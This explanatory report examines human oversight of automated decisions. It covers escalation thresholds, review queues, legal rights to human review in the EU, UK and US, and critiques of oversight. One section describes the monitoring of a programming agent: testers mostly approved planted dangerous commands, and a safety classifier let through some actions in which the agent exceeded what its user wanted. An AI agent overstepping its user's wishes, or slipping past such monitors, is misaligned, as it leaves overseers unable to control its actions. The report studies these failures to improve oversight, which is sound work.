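The calculation so far assumes that reviewers are equally good at every kind of case. In an approach called learning to defer, developers train a model to recognise the cases that a person would handle better. The model should hand over a case when its own chance of error exceeds the person's by more than R/E.

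This can change which cases go to people. Suppose a system that processes expense claims has a 10% chance of misreading a blurred receipt, and a person has a 9% chance. A review costs 4, and reducing the chance of error by one percentage point is worth 2, so the system should keep the case. On a receipt with a handwritten note, the system might have a 5% chance of error and the person 1%. That review is worth 8, so the case should go to a person even though the system is less likely to misread it.

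Social media platforms commonly send reviewers borderline posts, whose expected harm is close to the threshold for removal. Lykouris and Weng would sometimes give priority instead to a type of post that is usually harmless but whose harm varies a lot, such as jokes that contain a threat. A person who reads the post can tell whether the threat is serious, which the platform can't learn from the average for that type.

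Learning to defer needs data on how people decide, and those data describe particular reviewers under particular conditions. If experienced staff leave or the workload doubles, the model may keep sending people cases that they no longer handle better than it does.

### When more cases arrive than staff can review

Chow's rule doesn't account for the number of reviewers, and even a small percentage of cases can produce a very long queue. Jarmak gives the example of a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, which is 10,000 false alarms in a million such actions. If there are also 100 harmful actions and the monitor flags 90 of them, only about one flag in 112 is correct. Reviewers would soon learn to expect each flag to be false.

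Suppose the 4% threshold sends 600 cases a day to staff who can properly review 400. The backlog grows by 200 a day, so after ten working days, 2,000 cases are waiting, and a new case will wait five days for its turn.

Suppose that 60 of the 600 decisions are wrong and that reviewers with enough time catch half of those. Suppose also that the 200 least doubtful cases each have a 4% to 6% chance of being wrong, with an average of 5%. The table compares each remedy with having enough staff to review all 600 properly.

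| Response | Extra errors missed per day | Cost of those errors | Review cost saved | Net cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire enough staff for 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise the threshold to 6% and release the 200 least doubtful cases | 5 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Release 200 cases at random | 10 | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Rush all 600 and catch 30% of errors instead of 50% | 12 | 2,400 | 800 | 1,600 |

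Raising the threshold does little harm because the cases just above the old one were barely worth reviewing. Rushing reviews is the most harmful response here, and an organisation is likely to end up doing it if nobody makes a decision.

Hiring is slightly better than setting a higher threshold, but it takes time, and the team needs some spare capacity. If 500 cases arrive one day and 700 the next, a team that can review exactly 600 a day ends the second day with 100 unreviewed, because it can't use the first day's idle hours on the second day's cases.

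Holding cases until a reviewer is free works on a busy day if quieter days follow and the delay does little harm, but it can't make up a permanent shortfall of 200 a day. For some decisions, waiting also makes review pointless. In their model, Lykouris and Weng assume that people look at a post only for a limited time, so removing it after that protects nobody.

Narrowing the system's scope means no longer letting it handle some types of case. In a laboratory this would lengthen the queue, since the blood samples would still arrive and the same staff would have to deal with them. It works better for software agents, because a deployer can give them fewer tasks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal and technical framework in which the deployer sets a permitted rate of escalation. If an agent exceeds that rate, the framework either narrows what the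 agent may do or requires a second approver. Narrowing would relieve the reviewers. A second approver might make each decision more careful, but would roughly double the staff time each case takes, and staff time is already short. Blycha and colleagues have not yet tested the framework but plan to do so by simulation.

Lykouris and Weng propose a threshold that rises as the queue grows. Their algorithm sends a post to a reviewer only if the harm that a review could prevent is greater than the harm from delaying other posts, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. Reviewers therefore see some posts on quiet days that a fixed threshold would have left to the software, but only those where a review matters most when the queue is long.

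The paper also proves a limit on the algorithm's losses compared with the best possible result with the same staff. If posts stay in view 100 times as long, this limit rises only tenfold, whereas losses from using only software or only people can rise a hundredfold. In simulations, the algorithm did substantially better than methods that ignore the queue.

One drawback of a moving threshold is that two identical cases can get different treatment because one arrived on a busy day. That may be acceptable for social media posts, but a taxpayer could reasonably object. A deployer that uses a moving threshold should at least record its level for each decision, so that a later review can find the decisions issued when it was high.

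### What an escalation must contain

Jarmak lists five things that must come with a flag: a named person who owns the decision, the evidence, the verdicts available to that person, what the system has paused, and what will restart it. Without them, staff may leave the flag unread or pass it from team to team. The list is design advice, and nobody has measured how much difference it makes, but each item gives the reviewer information they would otherwise have to ask for.

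In the ferritin laboratory, with the correct limit of 30 in place, the scientist on duty might get a message showing that a patient's result is 31, down from 85 four months ago. The message gives the options of releasing the result, repeating the test or adding a comment for the doctor. The ferritin result stays on hold while the patient's other results go out. If the scientist hasn't answered by four o'clock, the message goes to the head of the laboratory. Jarmak's list doesn't include a deadline, but without one a case could stay on hold indefinitely.

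The owner must have the power to act on the message. Jarmak says the owner should be able to reject the work, ask for more evidence, narrow what the system may do or let it continue, because naming someone without these powers "assigns accountability without control". A deployer can test this by sending a real rejection through the process and checking whether the work stops.

An agent that keeps working while it waits for a reviewer's answer may build several further steps on an action that the reviewer then rejects, but if everything stops, one doubtful case holds up a lot of harmless work. The deployer therefore has to decide in advance which later actions must wait.

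Approvals can also go out of date. If someone amends an expense claim after the reviewer has seen it, the old approval shouldn't cover the new version. In Blycha and colleagues' framework, the reviewer approves an exact description of one act, and the software can then carry out only that act.

The deployer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. If the system releases the case by default, doubtful cases go out without review when staff are busiest. If it refuses by default, a patient may run out of medicine or a shopper's card may be blocked at the till. The better default is usually the outcome that is easier to undo. Software that renews prescriptions could authorise one week's supply while the full renewal waits for a pharmacist, and a laboratory could hold a result and tell the doctor it will be late.

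Passing the case to a second person is a sensible first step, but that person may be away too, so the system still needs a final default. Counting how often the default applies is also useful, because if it settles a large share of the cases, people are no longer reviewing those cases, even though the procedure still requires it.

### Confident errors

The main objection to the second view is that a system passes on only the cases it marks as doubtful, so nobody sees its confident errors. The mistyped ferritin limit is an example, because nothing prompts the software to hold the results it gets wrong. A stricter threshold would hardly help, because the software uses the same mistaken limit to work out which results are doubtful.

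The problem can perpetuate itself if the system learns from its reviewers. Lykouris and Weng call this selective sampling. Reviewers label only the posts the system sends them, so if it wrongly treats some type of post as harmless, it may never receive the labels that would correct it. A platform could set aside some reviewers to label other posts, but Lykouris and Weng think a fixed allocation wastes staff time when the number of posts varies. Their algorithm instead sends some posts for review mainly because the answer would help it classify later ones. These posts go to the front of the queue, but the algorithm allows only one at a time so that they don't take up too much of the reviewers' time.

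This works for types of post on which the algorithm has too little data, but it still relies on the algorithm's own estimate of its uncertainty, which would not reveal a mistyped limit. Random checks would reveal such an error because they don't depend on that estimate. The usual reply to the objection is therefore that escalation must come with random checks of the cases the system released. Jarmak recommends this too, with extra samples from groups where the monitor is likely to fail. Staff then have to weight the results to match the real mix of cases, or the extra samples will make the system look worse than it is.

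The checks take staff time away from doubtful cases, but the loss can be small. In the example with 600 cases, reviewers who can handle 400 see only those with at least a 6% chance of being wrong. If they spend 20 of their 400 reviews on random cases, they give up 20 reviews of doubtful cases that would have prevented 0.6 errors in total, worth 120 a day. The reviewers have to examine the random cases fully, which many German tax officials did not do.

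### Escalation in software agents

Software agents are a hard case for this view, because one agent can take hundreds of actions in an afternoon and its user has other work to do. Much of the published data concerns Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In its manual mode, the agent asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

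A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts a task, so they evidently do object when they are asked less often and about the direction of the work.

To find out whether users read the requests, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a practice environment and had less to lose than with their own code, so ordinary users may do better.

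The hand-over threshold depends heavily on these figures. If an error costs 200 and a review costs 4, reviewers who catch 13.6% of errors are worth asking only when the chance of error is above about 15%. If they catch only 5% of errors, the threshold rises to 40%. Each unnecessary question also does harm that Chow's rule leaves out, because it makes people less likely to notice a dangerous command later.

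Anthropic responded by having its agent ask far fewer questions. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit files in the current project without a check. Most other actions go to a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to allow them. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one blocked. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 0.4% for both passes together.

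When auto mode blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the software ends the process. Auto mode therefore has a clear trigger for escalation and a clear default, and it sends very few cases to a person.

The classifier makes confident errors. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it allowed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Because the classifier allowed these actions, a rule that calls in a person after a set number of blocked actions would not catch them.

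The classifier still did much better than the testers, blocking 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, although it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The comparison supports the second view's claim that asking people about everything is a poor use of their attention. It doesn't show that people would do badly if they were asked rarely and given good evidence, because the testers faced the usual stream of routine requests.

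Users can also step in without being asked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which predates the change of default, found that newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

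Anthropic infers from this that experienced users monitor the agent actively instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but users who approve each step also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request. The figures also don't measure how many harmful actions users noticed in time.

The agent stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which looks like the beginnings of useful escalation. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for approval for an action in only 11%. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Checking whether it stops at the right moments would require someone to examine a sample of the turns in which it didn't ask.

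*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined how 400 people's reviews changed over time as they repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects during 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of people's reviews to the last.

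Yu and colleagues think growing workloads and habit are the most likely explanation. The submissions had not become smaller, and approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects. But the researchers did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, and developers updated the agents during the year. If the code improved, careful reviewers would also have approved more of it and found less to comment on. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which uses the same collection of reviews, finds a shift in the same direction but suggests it may be too small to show up in the wording of reviewers' comments.

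This uncertainty matters for any scheme that gives a system more freedom when people keep approving its actions. Jarmak describes one practitioner's proposal to give a system more freedom over a type of action once people approve about 95% of requests unchanged, and points out that no measurement supports the figure. Blycha and colleagues suggest that software could learn from past approvals and propose a new rule wherever the responsible person always says yes, which that person would have to agree to.

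Claude Code's users would already pass the 95% test, but Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Before relying on approvals in this way, a deployer could occasionally insert a harmless imitation of a case that people should reject, as Anthropic did.

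## The third view: let the people affected ask for a human review

Software that assigns high confidence to a wrong decision won't pass the case to a reviewer, but the person affected may see the mistake at once. Suppose a library's software stops members from reserving books for a month if they fail to collect three reservations. One member has three missed collections on her record, but on one of those days she went to the branch and found it closed because of a burst pipe. The software has no data about the closure, so it treats her case as clear. Someone checking a sample of decisions would probably miss the mistake too, because they would see the same record and a rule that had worked as intended.

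The third view is that a blocked library member should be able to explain her circumstances to someone who can lift the block. One argument for this is that she knows facts the system lacks, and asking her takes far less work than collecting data on every burst pipe. Another is that an organisation that imposes something on people owes them a hearing. This would hold even if the library could show that 99% of its blocks were right, because that figure doesn't address a member's claim that her own block is wrong.

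But people object only to mistakes that they can recognise and that harm them, so their requests can't replace sample checks. The ferritin patients, for instance, wouldn't ask for a review.

### The steps of a challenge

To get the block lifted, the library member has to learn of the decision, find out the reasons, decide that objecting is worth the trouble, submit her objection, get a ruling and receive a remedy. People can drop out at any of these six steps. If 90% of the wrongly blocked members who reached each step completed it, only 53% would receive a remedy (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). At 70% per step, the figure would be 12%.

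If the library's app simply greys out the "reserve" button, members may think the app is broken and not realise they have been blocked. The library should tell them that its software has blocked their reservations, how long the block lasts and how to object.

The reasons have to be specific enough to check. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, which summarises a comment Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's draft rules in October 2026, gives the example of a rejected job applicant. Knowing that the employer considered "employment information" doesn't help the applicant much. If the employer says its records showed four months of relevant experience when it wanted twelve, the applicant can dispute the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or its conclusion. Similarly, "repeated non-collection" is of little use to the library member, but a list of dates and branches would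 let her spot the day of the burst pipe.

Detailed reasons can also help people cheat. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that disclosing people's scores could let them work out how a credit or fraud model works. German tax authorities keep their risk filter secret for much the same reason. The risk is smaller for a library, because a member who learns how the rule works will mostly use that knowledge to collect her books.

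She then has to decide whether to bother. Suppose avoiding the block is worth ten minutes of her time and she thinks she has an even chance of succeeding. She will object only if doing so takes less than five minutes. The lower the stakes, the easier the process has to be, and few people appeal even when they have more to lose.

When she objects, she needs room to give facts that the library didn't think to ask about. A menu offering only "I was ill" and "I forgot" doesn't let her report a burst pipe. The free-text field on German tax returns lets people add such facts before the decision, and the library could offer one afterwards.

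Finally, someone has to rule on the objection, and a ruling in her favour has to both lift the block and remove the missed collection from her record. If it stayed on her record, the next missed collection would trigger another block.

### Article 22 and "similarly significant" effects

The best-known legal right to a human review comes from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them.

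An organisation may still make such a decision only if it needs the decision to enter into or carry out a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises the decision, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. "Human intervention" here means a human review of one person's case, and doesn't include suspending the system or changing its rules.

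The article's scope depends on the words "solely", "legal" and "similarly significantly". The article still applies if a person approves every output without looking at it. The EU's Court of Justice went further in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, holding that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or duties, as a tax notice does when it sets what a person owes. The article sets no minimum amount, so a tax notice that is €5 too high still has a legal effect.

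The "similarly significant" test depends on how serious the effect is. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. In guidelines they revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities also consider whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or, at the extreme, lead to exclusion or discrimination. Decisions about access to health services or university would normally qualify, but a month without library reservations almost certainly wouldn't.

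In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The change would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

National governments negotiate such proposals in the Council of the EU. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council compromise text appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports what the governments decided on personal data, cookies and security incidents, but doesn't mention Article 22. White adds that talks between the institutions can start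 only after the European Parliament settles its own position. As of December 2026, the proposal hasn't become law, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

### The UK since February 2026

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions.

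The threshold is much the same as before. The new articles apply to decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect and that no person was meaningfully involved in making. But organisations may now automate these decisions more freely. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent for most such decisions, although tighter conditions still apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

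In return, Article 22C requires four safeguards. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains what the regulator expects under each. The information must be about the particular decision, so repeating a general privacy notice isn't enough. When the organisation gives the decision, it should also explain how to object. It must act on a request within a month, or three if the request is complex or the person has made several.

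The ICO also states that spot checks don't satisfy the right to human intervention, because the person affected has to start the review. A deployer that follows the first view perfectly, with a good stop button and thousands of random checks, would still break UK law if its decisions were significant and people had no way to ask for a review.

This guidance isn't final. The ICO published it for consultation on 31 March 2026, and its *ADM impact assessment* (2026), from May, still describes it as a draft. The four safeguards are in the legislation, so they apply whatever happens to the guidance.

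### Colorado and California

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, covers more kinds of automation than the European rules but fewer areas of life. It applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, even if a person makes the final choice. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and public benefits.

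People have a right to a review only after an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or a much worse price. The deployer then has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's part in it, and to explain how the person can exercise their rights. The person can ask for instructions on correcting inaccurate personal data, and for a "meaningful human review". The right to correct data doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores, so an applicant could correct a wrong employment date but would need the human review to dispute a low score based on correct dates.

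The deployer has to offer that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". This qualification could matter most for decisions about small sums, because a $20 review is easier to call unreasonable when the decision concerns $15.

The act excludes "low-stakes or routine decisions", such as routine scheduling and customer service triage, unless they materially influence someone's access to a listed service or its price. It separately excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, which probably covers many blocked card payments. Most of the act also doesn't apply to health-care providers in Colorado that fall under the federal health privacy law. If the ferritin laboratory were part of a Colorado hospital, its main duty under the act would be to give patients a general notice that the hospital uses advanced technologies.

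The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state's attorney general had to write detailed rules first. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiting newsletter, reports that the attorney general adopted them on 19 November 2026 but that they weren't yet final on 3 December. Under the adopted text, a deployer must confirm a request for review within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it. If a person merely saw a score before deciding, the rules presume that the score materially influenced the decision, and the deployer has to produce evidence to the contrary.

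Only the attorney general can enforce the act, usually after giving the deployer 60 days to fix the violation. Enforcement is currently on hold. The AI company xAI sued over Colorado's earlier AI law, and the National Law Review, a legal news site, reports that a federal court stayed enforcement on 27 April at the joint request of xAI and the attorney general. According to Staney, the stay lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. The new act will probably make many of xAI's claims moot, according to the National Law Review, because it dropped the duties on algorithmic discrimination that were central to the case.

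California's rules start on the same day. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), businesses there must let people either opt out of significant automated decisions or appeal to a person with authority to overturn them, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions systems. The rules apply only to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and only if the technology substantially replaces human decision-making.

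### What the thresholds leave out

The library member can't rely on any of these laws. The effect on her is too small for the European rules, and reserving a novel is unlikely to count as an essential government service in Colorado. Most other decisions that an organisation would call low-stakes also fall outside these laws, except those with legal effects, such as small tax assessments. A threshold makes sense for duties that a regulator enforces, but it lets a deployer comply fully with the law without a review process for most of its automated decisions.

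The legal process would be too slow for these decisions anyway. Under the UK's deadline, the library could wait until the last day of a month-long block to answer. In Colorado, the deployer has 30 days to send the explanation and 45 to complete the review, so an answer could arrive 75 days after the decision, even if the person objected as soon as the explanation came.

### A request channel for low-stakes decisions

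The library could do better with little effort. Its message about the block would list the three missed collections, with a "this is wrong" button beside each one and an optional box for an explanation. The software already has the member's name and record, so she wouldn't have to type them again. Pressing the button would count as a complete request, and she would immediately get a confirmation with a date for the reply.

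The request should also pause the block. Contestability's comment proposes protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending, and for a month-long block a pause is the simplest way to provide it. If the objection is unfounded, the library can restart the block and has lost very little.

Suppose the library promises a reply within two working days. If nobody answers by then, the software would cancel the block and tell the member. The library, rather than the member, would then bear the consequences of a late reply. Without this default, an overworked library could ignore requests until the blocks expired.

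Some members would learn to press the button every time, hoping nobody answers. The library could limit each member to one reversal by default every six months and pass later unanswered requests to a manager. It should also count these reversals. If staff can answer 30 requests a day and 45 arrive, the software will cancel 15 unreviewed blocks a day, and the library needs either more staff or fewer blocks.

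Reversal by default works badly if the person asking for a review may be the one the decision is meant to stop. A thief with a stolen card could ask for a review and wait for the bank to miss its deadline. The bank would do better to confirm the payment through a phone number it already has for the customer, and to keep the block until someone answers.

Software can deal with some objections without a person. If the library keeps a list of branch closures, a program could compare it with the member's dates and lift the block within seconds. The library should let the program accept objections but leave every refusal to a person. A wrong acceptance does the library little harm, while an automatic refusal would leave the member still blocked, with no person having reviewed her objection.

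### A review that can change the result

If a clerk opens the member's record, counts three missed collections and confirms the block, the clerk has only repeated the software's calculation. To do more, the clerk has to consider something the software left out and be able to change the outcome.

The ICO's draft guidance covers both. Reviewers should see all the data the system used, consider any further evidence from the person, and have the discretion and authority to alter the decision. They should also understand the system's limitations, and the organisation should keep a record of how they carried out the review. For the library, this means the clerk reads the explanation, can look up closures or phone the branch, and can lift the block without asking a manager.

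Colorado's act defines a meaningful review in similar terms. The reviewer must be trained for the task, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and understand the main factors behind the output. The act also requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output". The rule is sensible, but compliance is hard to verify from outside, because a reviewer who agrees with the software after careful thought reaches the same result as one who agrees out of habit.

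People disagree about how much detail the rules should add. Seyfarth, a law firm, says the August 2026 draft makes human review a staffed and documented process, with an independent reviewer where feasible. Crenshaw objected to the October draft, arguing that the act requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. But that leaves out much of the act's definition, including the duty to consider primary evidence, without which the clerk who only recounts the missed collections would meet the requirement.

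For low-stakes decisions, a full investigation by an independent reviewer would usually take more effort than the mistake justifies. The library can instead have a clerk spend a few minutes on each request. To test the process, it can occasionally submit an invented objection that should succeed, such as one about a day when the branch really was closed, and check whether the clerk lifts the block.

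### Floods of requests

Businesses worry that an easy channel will attract more requests than they can handle. *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, raises this concern about extending notices, and the right to a review that comes with them, to routine operational decisions. It warns that a "high volume of low stakes notifications" would use up staff time needed for people with serious cases, such as those who have lost a job. CCIA wants the rules to apply only above a clear threshold of importance.

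The concern about serious cases is reasonable if the same staff handle everything. A company that automates both dismissals and shift swaps should keep objections to them in separate queues, with different deadlines and a lighter standard of review for shift swaps. But the concern doesn't show that people with small complaints should have nowhere to take them.

The ICO replies that unclear decisions cause many of the requests. People who receive incomplete or confusing information may ask for a review just to find out what happened. A clear explanation lets them see whether they have grounds to object and makes the objections they do send more relevant, which shortens each review.

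The ICO offers no figures for this. Clear reasons could also increase the number of requests, because more people would notice that the decision about them was wrong. Suppose the library issues 4,000 blocks a month, 200 of them wrong, and a review takes ten minutes. The table shows how requests might change in two invented scenarios.

| What members receive | Requests | Wrong blocks among them | Staff hours | Staff minutes per wrong block found |
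|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare notice of the block | 400 | 80 | 67 | 50 |
| Clear reasons, and fewer requests | 250 | 150 | 42 | 17 |
| Clear reasons, but more requests | 500 | 160 | 83 | 31 |

Even in the last scenario, where the ICO is wrong about the number of requests, the library finds twice as many wrong blocks as with a bare notice, and each takes less staff time to find. The total staff time still matters to a library with only 70 hours to spare. It could start with one branch and count the requests before extending the channel to the rest.

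Many requests also share a cause. If the burst pipe led to 60 wrong blocks, the library can lift them all after the first successful objection, which saves up to 59 reviews and helps members who would never have objected. The ICO recommends monitoring the outcomes because the system itself may be at fault if reviewers regularly change decisions after a challenge. If clerks keep lifting blocks from the same branch, the library should correct that branch's records before hiring another clerk.

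## The fourth view: human oversight cannot make up for a poor system

People who hold the fourth view think organisations often use human oversight to make up for a system they should fix, as the library would if it hired another clerk instead of correcting a branch's records. In their view, the person assigned to catch the system's mistakes misses many of them, and others worry less about the system because that person is there. They would rather spend the effort earlier, on building and testing the system and on deciding whether to use it at all.

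Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that an organisation wouldn't need the software if it had enough staff to review every decision carefully enough to defend it as their own, because those staff could make the decisions themselves. Since the organisation doesn't have enough staff to do this, its reviewers get responsibility for the outcomes but little power over the system.

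### What Green found in 41 policies

Green (2022) makes the argument in the most detail, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green collected 41 documents: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court cases about disputed American tools that score people's risk in criminal justice and child welfare. Green uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision.

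Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. They don't define it precisely, but it generally means that reviewers can overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other information.

Green thinks all three approaches fail. An organisation can evade a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each output without reading it. Twelve of the laws let people request a human review after a decision, but many won't know about this right or have the means to use it, and the review comes only after the decision has harmed them.

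Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green cites a lot of evidence that they don't. Police in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often depart from algorithmic advice, frequently by detaining people despite a recommendation to release them. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same algorithmic score.

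As for meaningful involvement, most officials in high-stakes settings can already overrule the algorithm. Explanations of its reasoning can make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green adds a point the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983, that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check the machine.

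Some of the evidence counts against this view. Green reports that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors, and that people work better with an algorithm if they make a preliminary decision before seeing its answer. Green therefore calls it an open question how much oversight could improve, but doubts that training and design could fully solve the problem.

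### How oversight can protect a bad system

Green's second criticism is that these policies make poor systems look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, but let judges consult it when sentencing as long as they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that the score is useless if it doesn't change any sentences, and that if it does, it has to be accurate enough for that use, however much discretion judges have.

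Oversight also gives an organisation someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match, the technology companies blamed the people who had used the match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

With an error rate like that, even excellent investigators couldn't have made the system reliable. Of every 100 matches, 96 would be wrong. Investigators who rejected nine in ten of the wrong matches and kept all four right ones would still be left with about ten wrong matches. Green recommends improving a system that needs this much correction or no longer using it. For police facial recognition, Green wants a ban, because greater accuracy wouldn't remove the threat to civil liberties.

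### What an agency would have to show first

Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it. The agency would first check that the use isn't one that should be banned outright. It would then ask how much individual judgement the decision needs, and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task, given the stakes.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
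|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mainly or alone | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If the agency wants people to oversee the algorithm, it must also show that they can. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, because those experiments are quick to run, and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the algorithm is launched. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have similarly needed the council's approval to use surveillance technology. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm.

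The table is still useful for smaller decisions, although the proposal is meant for high-stakes ones and a public vote on library blocks would be absurd. The ferritin laboratory belongs in the top left-hand box if its limits are right, and Green warns that too much human involvement there could make decisions worse. If a limit is set at 3 instead of 30, the laboratory belongs in the box below, where people should decide.

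The demand for evidence about the overseers is unusual. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, points out that the GDPR requires human involvement but sets no standards for its quality. Levitina wants deployers to assess the reviewers' competence and performance as well as the software's. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) expects future compliance tests to range from checklists to experiments. Experiments are needed to find out whether staff would press a stop button, since a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

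### Twelve assumptions that the EDPS rejects

In September 2025 the EDPS reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Its report on human oversight lists twelve common assumptions and, for each, gives a case in which it proved wrong.

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal |
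| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions, including heart attacks |
| Automation doesn't affect people's judgement | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when AI gave them wrong suggestions |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool's predictions about who would reoffend |
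| Overseers have the authority to decide | An advisory group on Britain's 2020 exam-grading algorithm had no power to change how the regulator applied it |
| People and machines do better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software that pushed the nose down, and two aircraft crashed |
| Overseers have the means to override | Polish job centre advisers had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers forbade overrides |
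| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Oversight can make up for the system's flaws | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge it |
| Overseers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a domestic violence score |
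| Overseers are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| Overseers have the right intentions | Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme passed welfare debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume |

Some of these cases have little bearing on low-stakes decisions, because a pilot or driver has seconds to react, while a laboratory or tax office usually has hours or days. The Polish and Australian cases are more relevant, even though the decisions mattered a great deal to the people concerned. Poland's software sorted job seekers into three groups that received different amounts of help, and Australia's Robodebt compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records. In both countries, staff had the formal power to intervene, which might have satisfied a policy that required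 only a "clear mechanism", but their managers had made that power hard to use.

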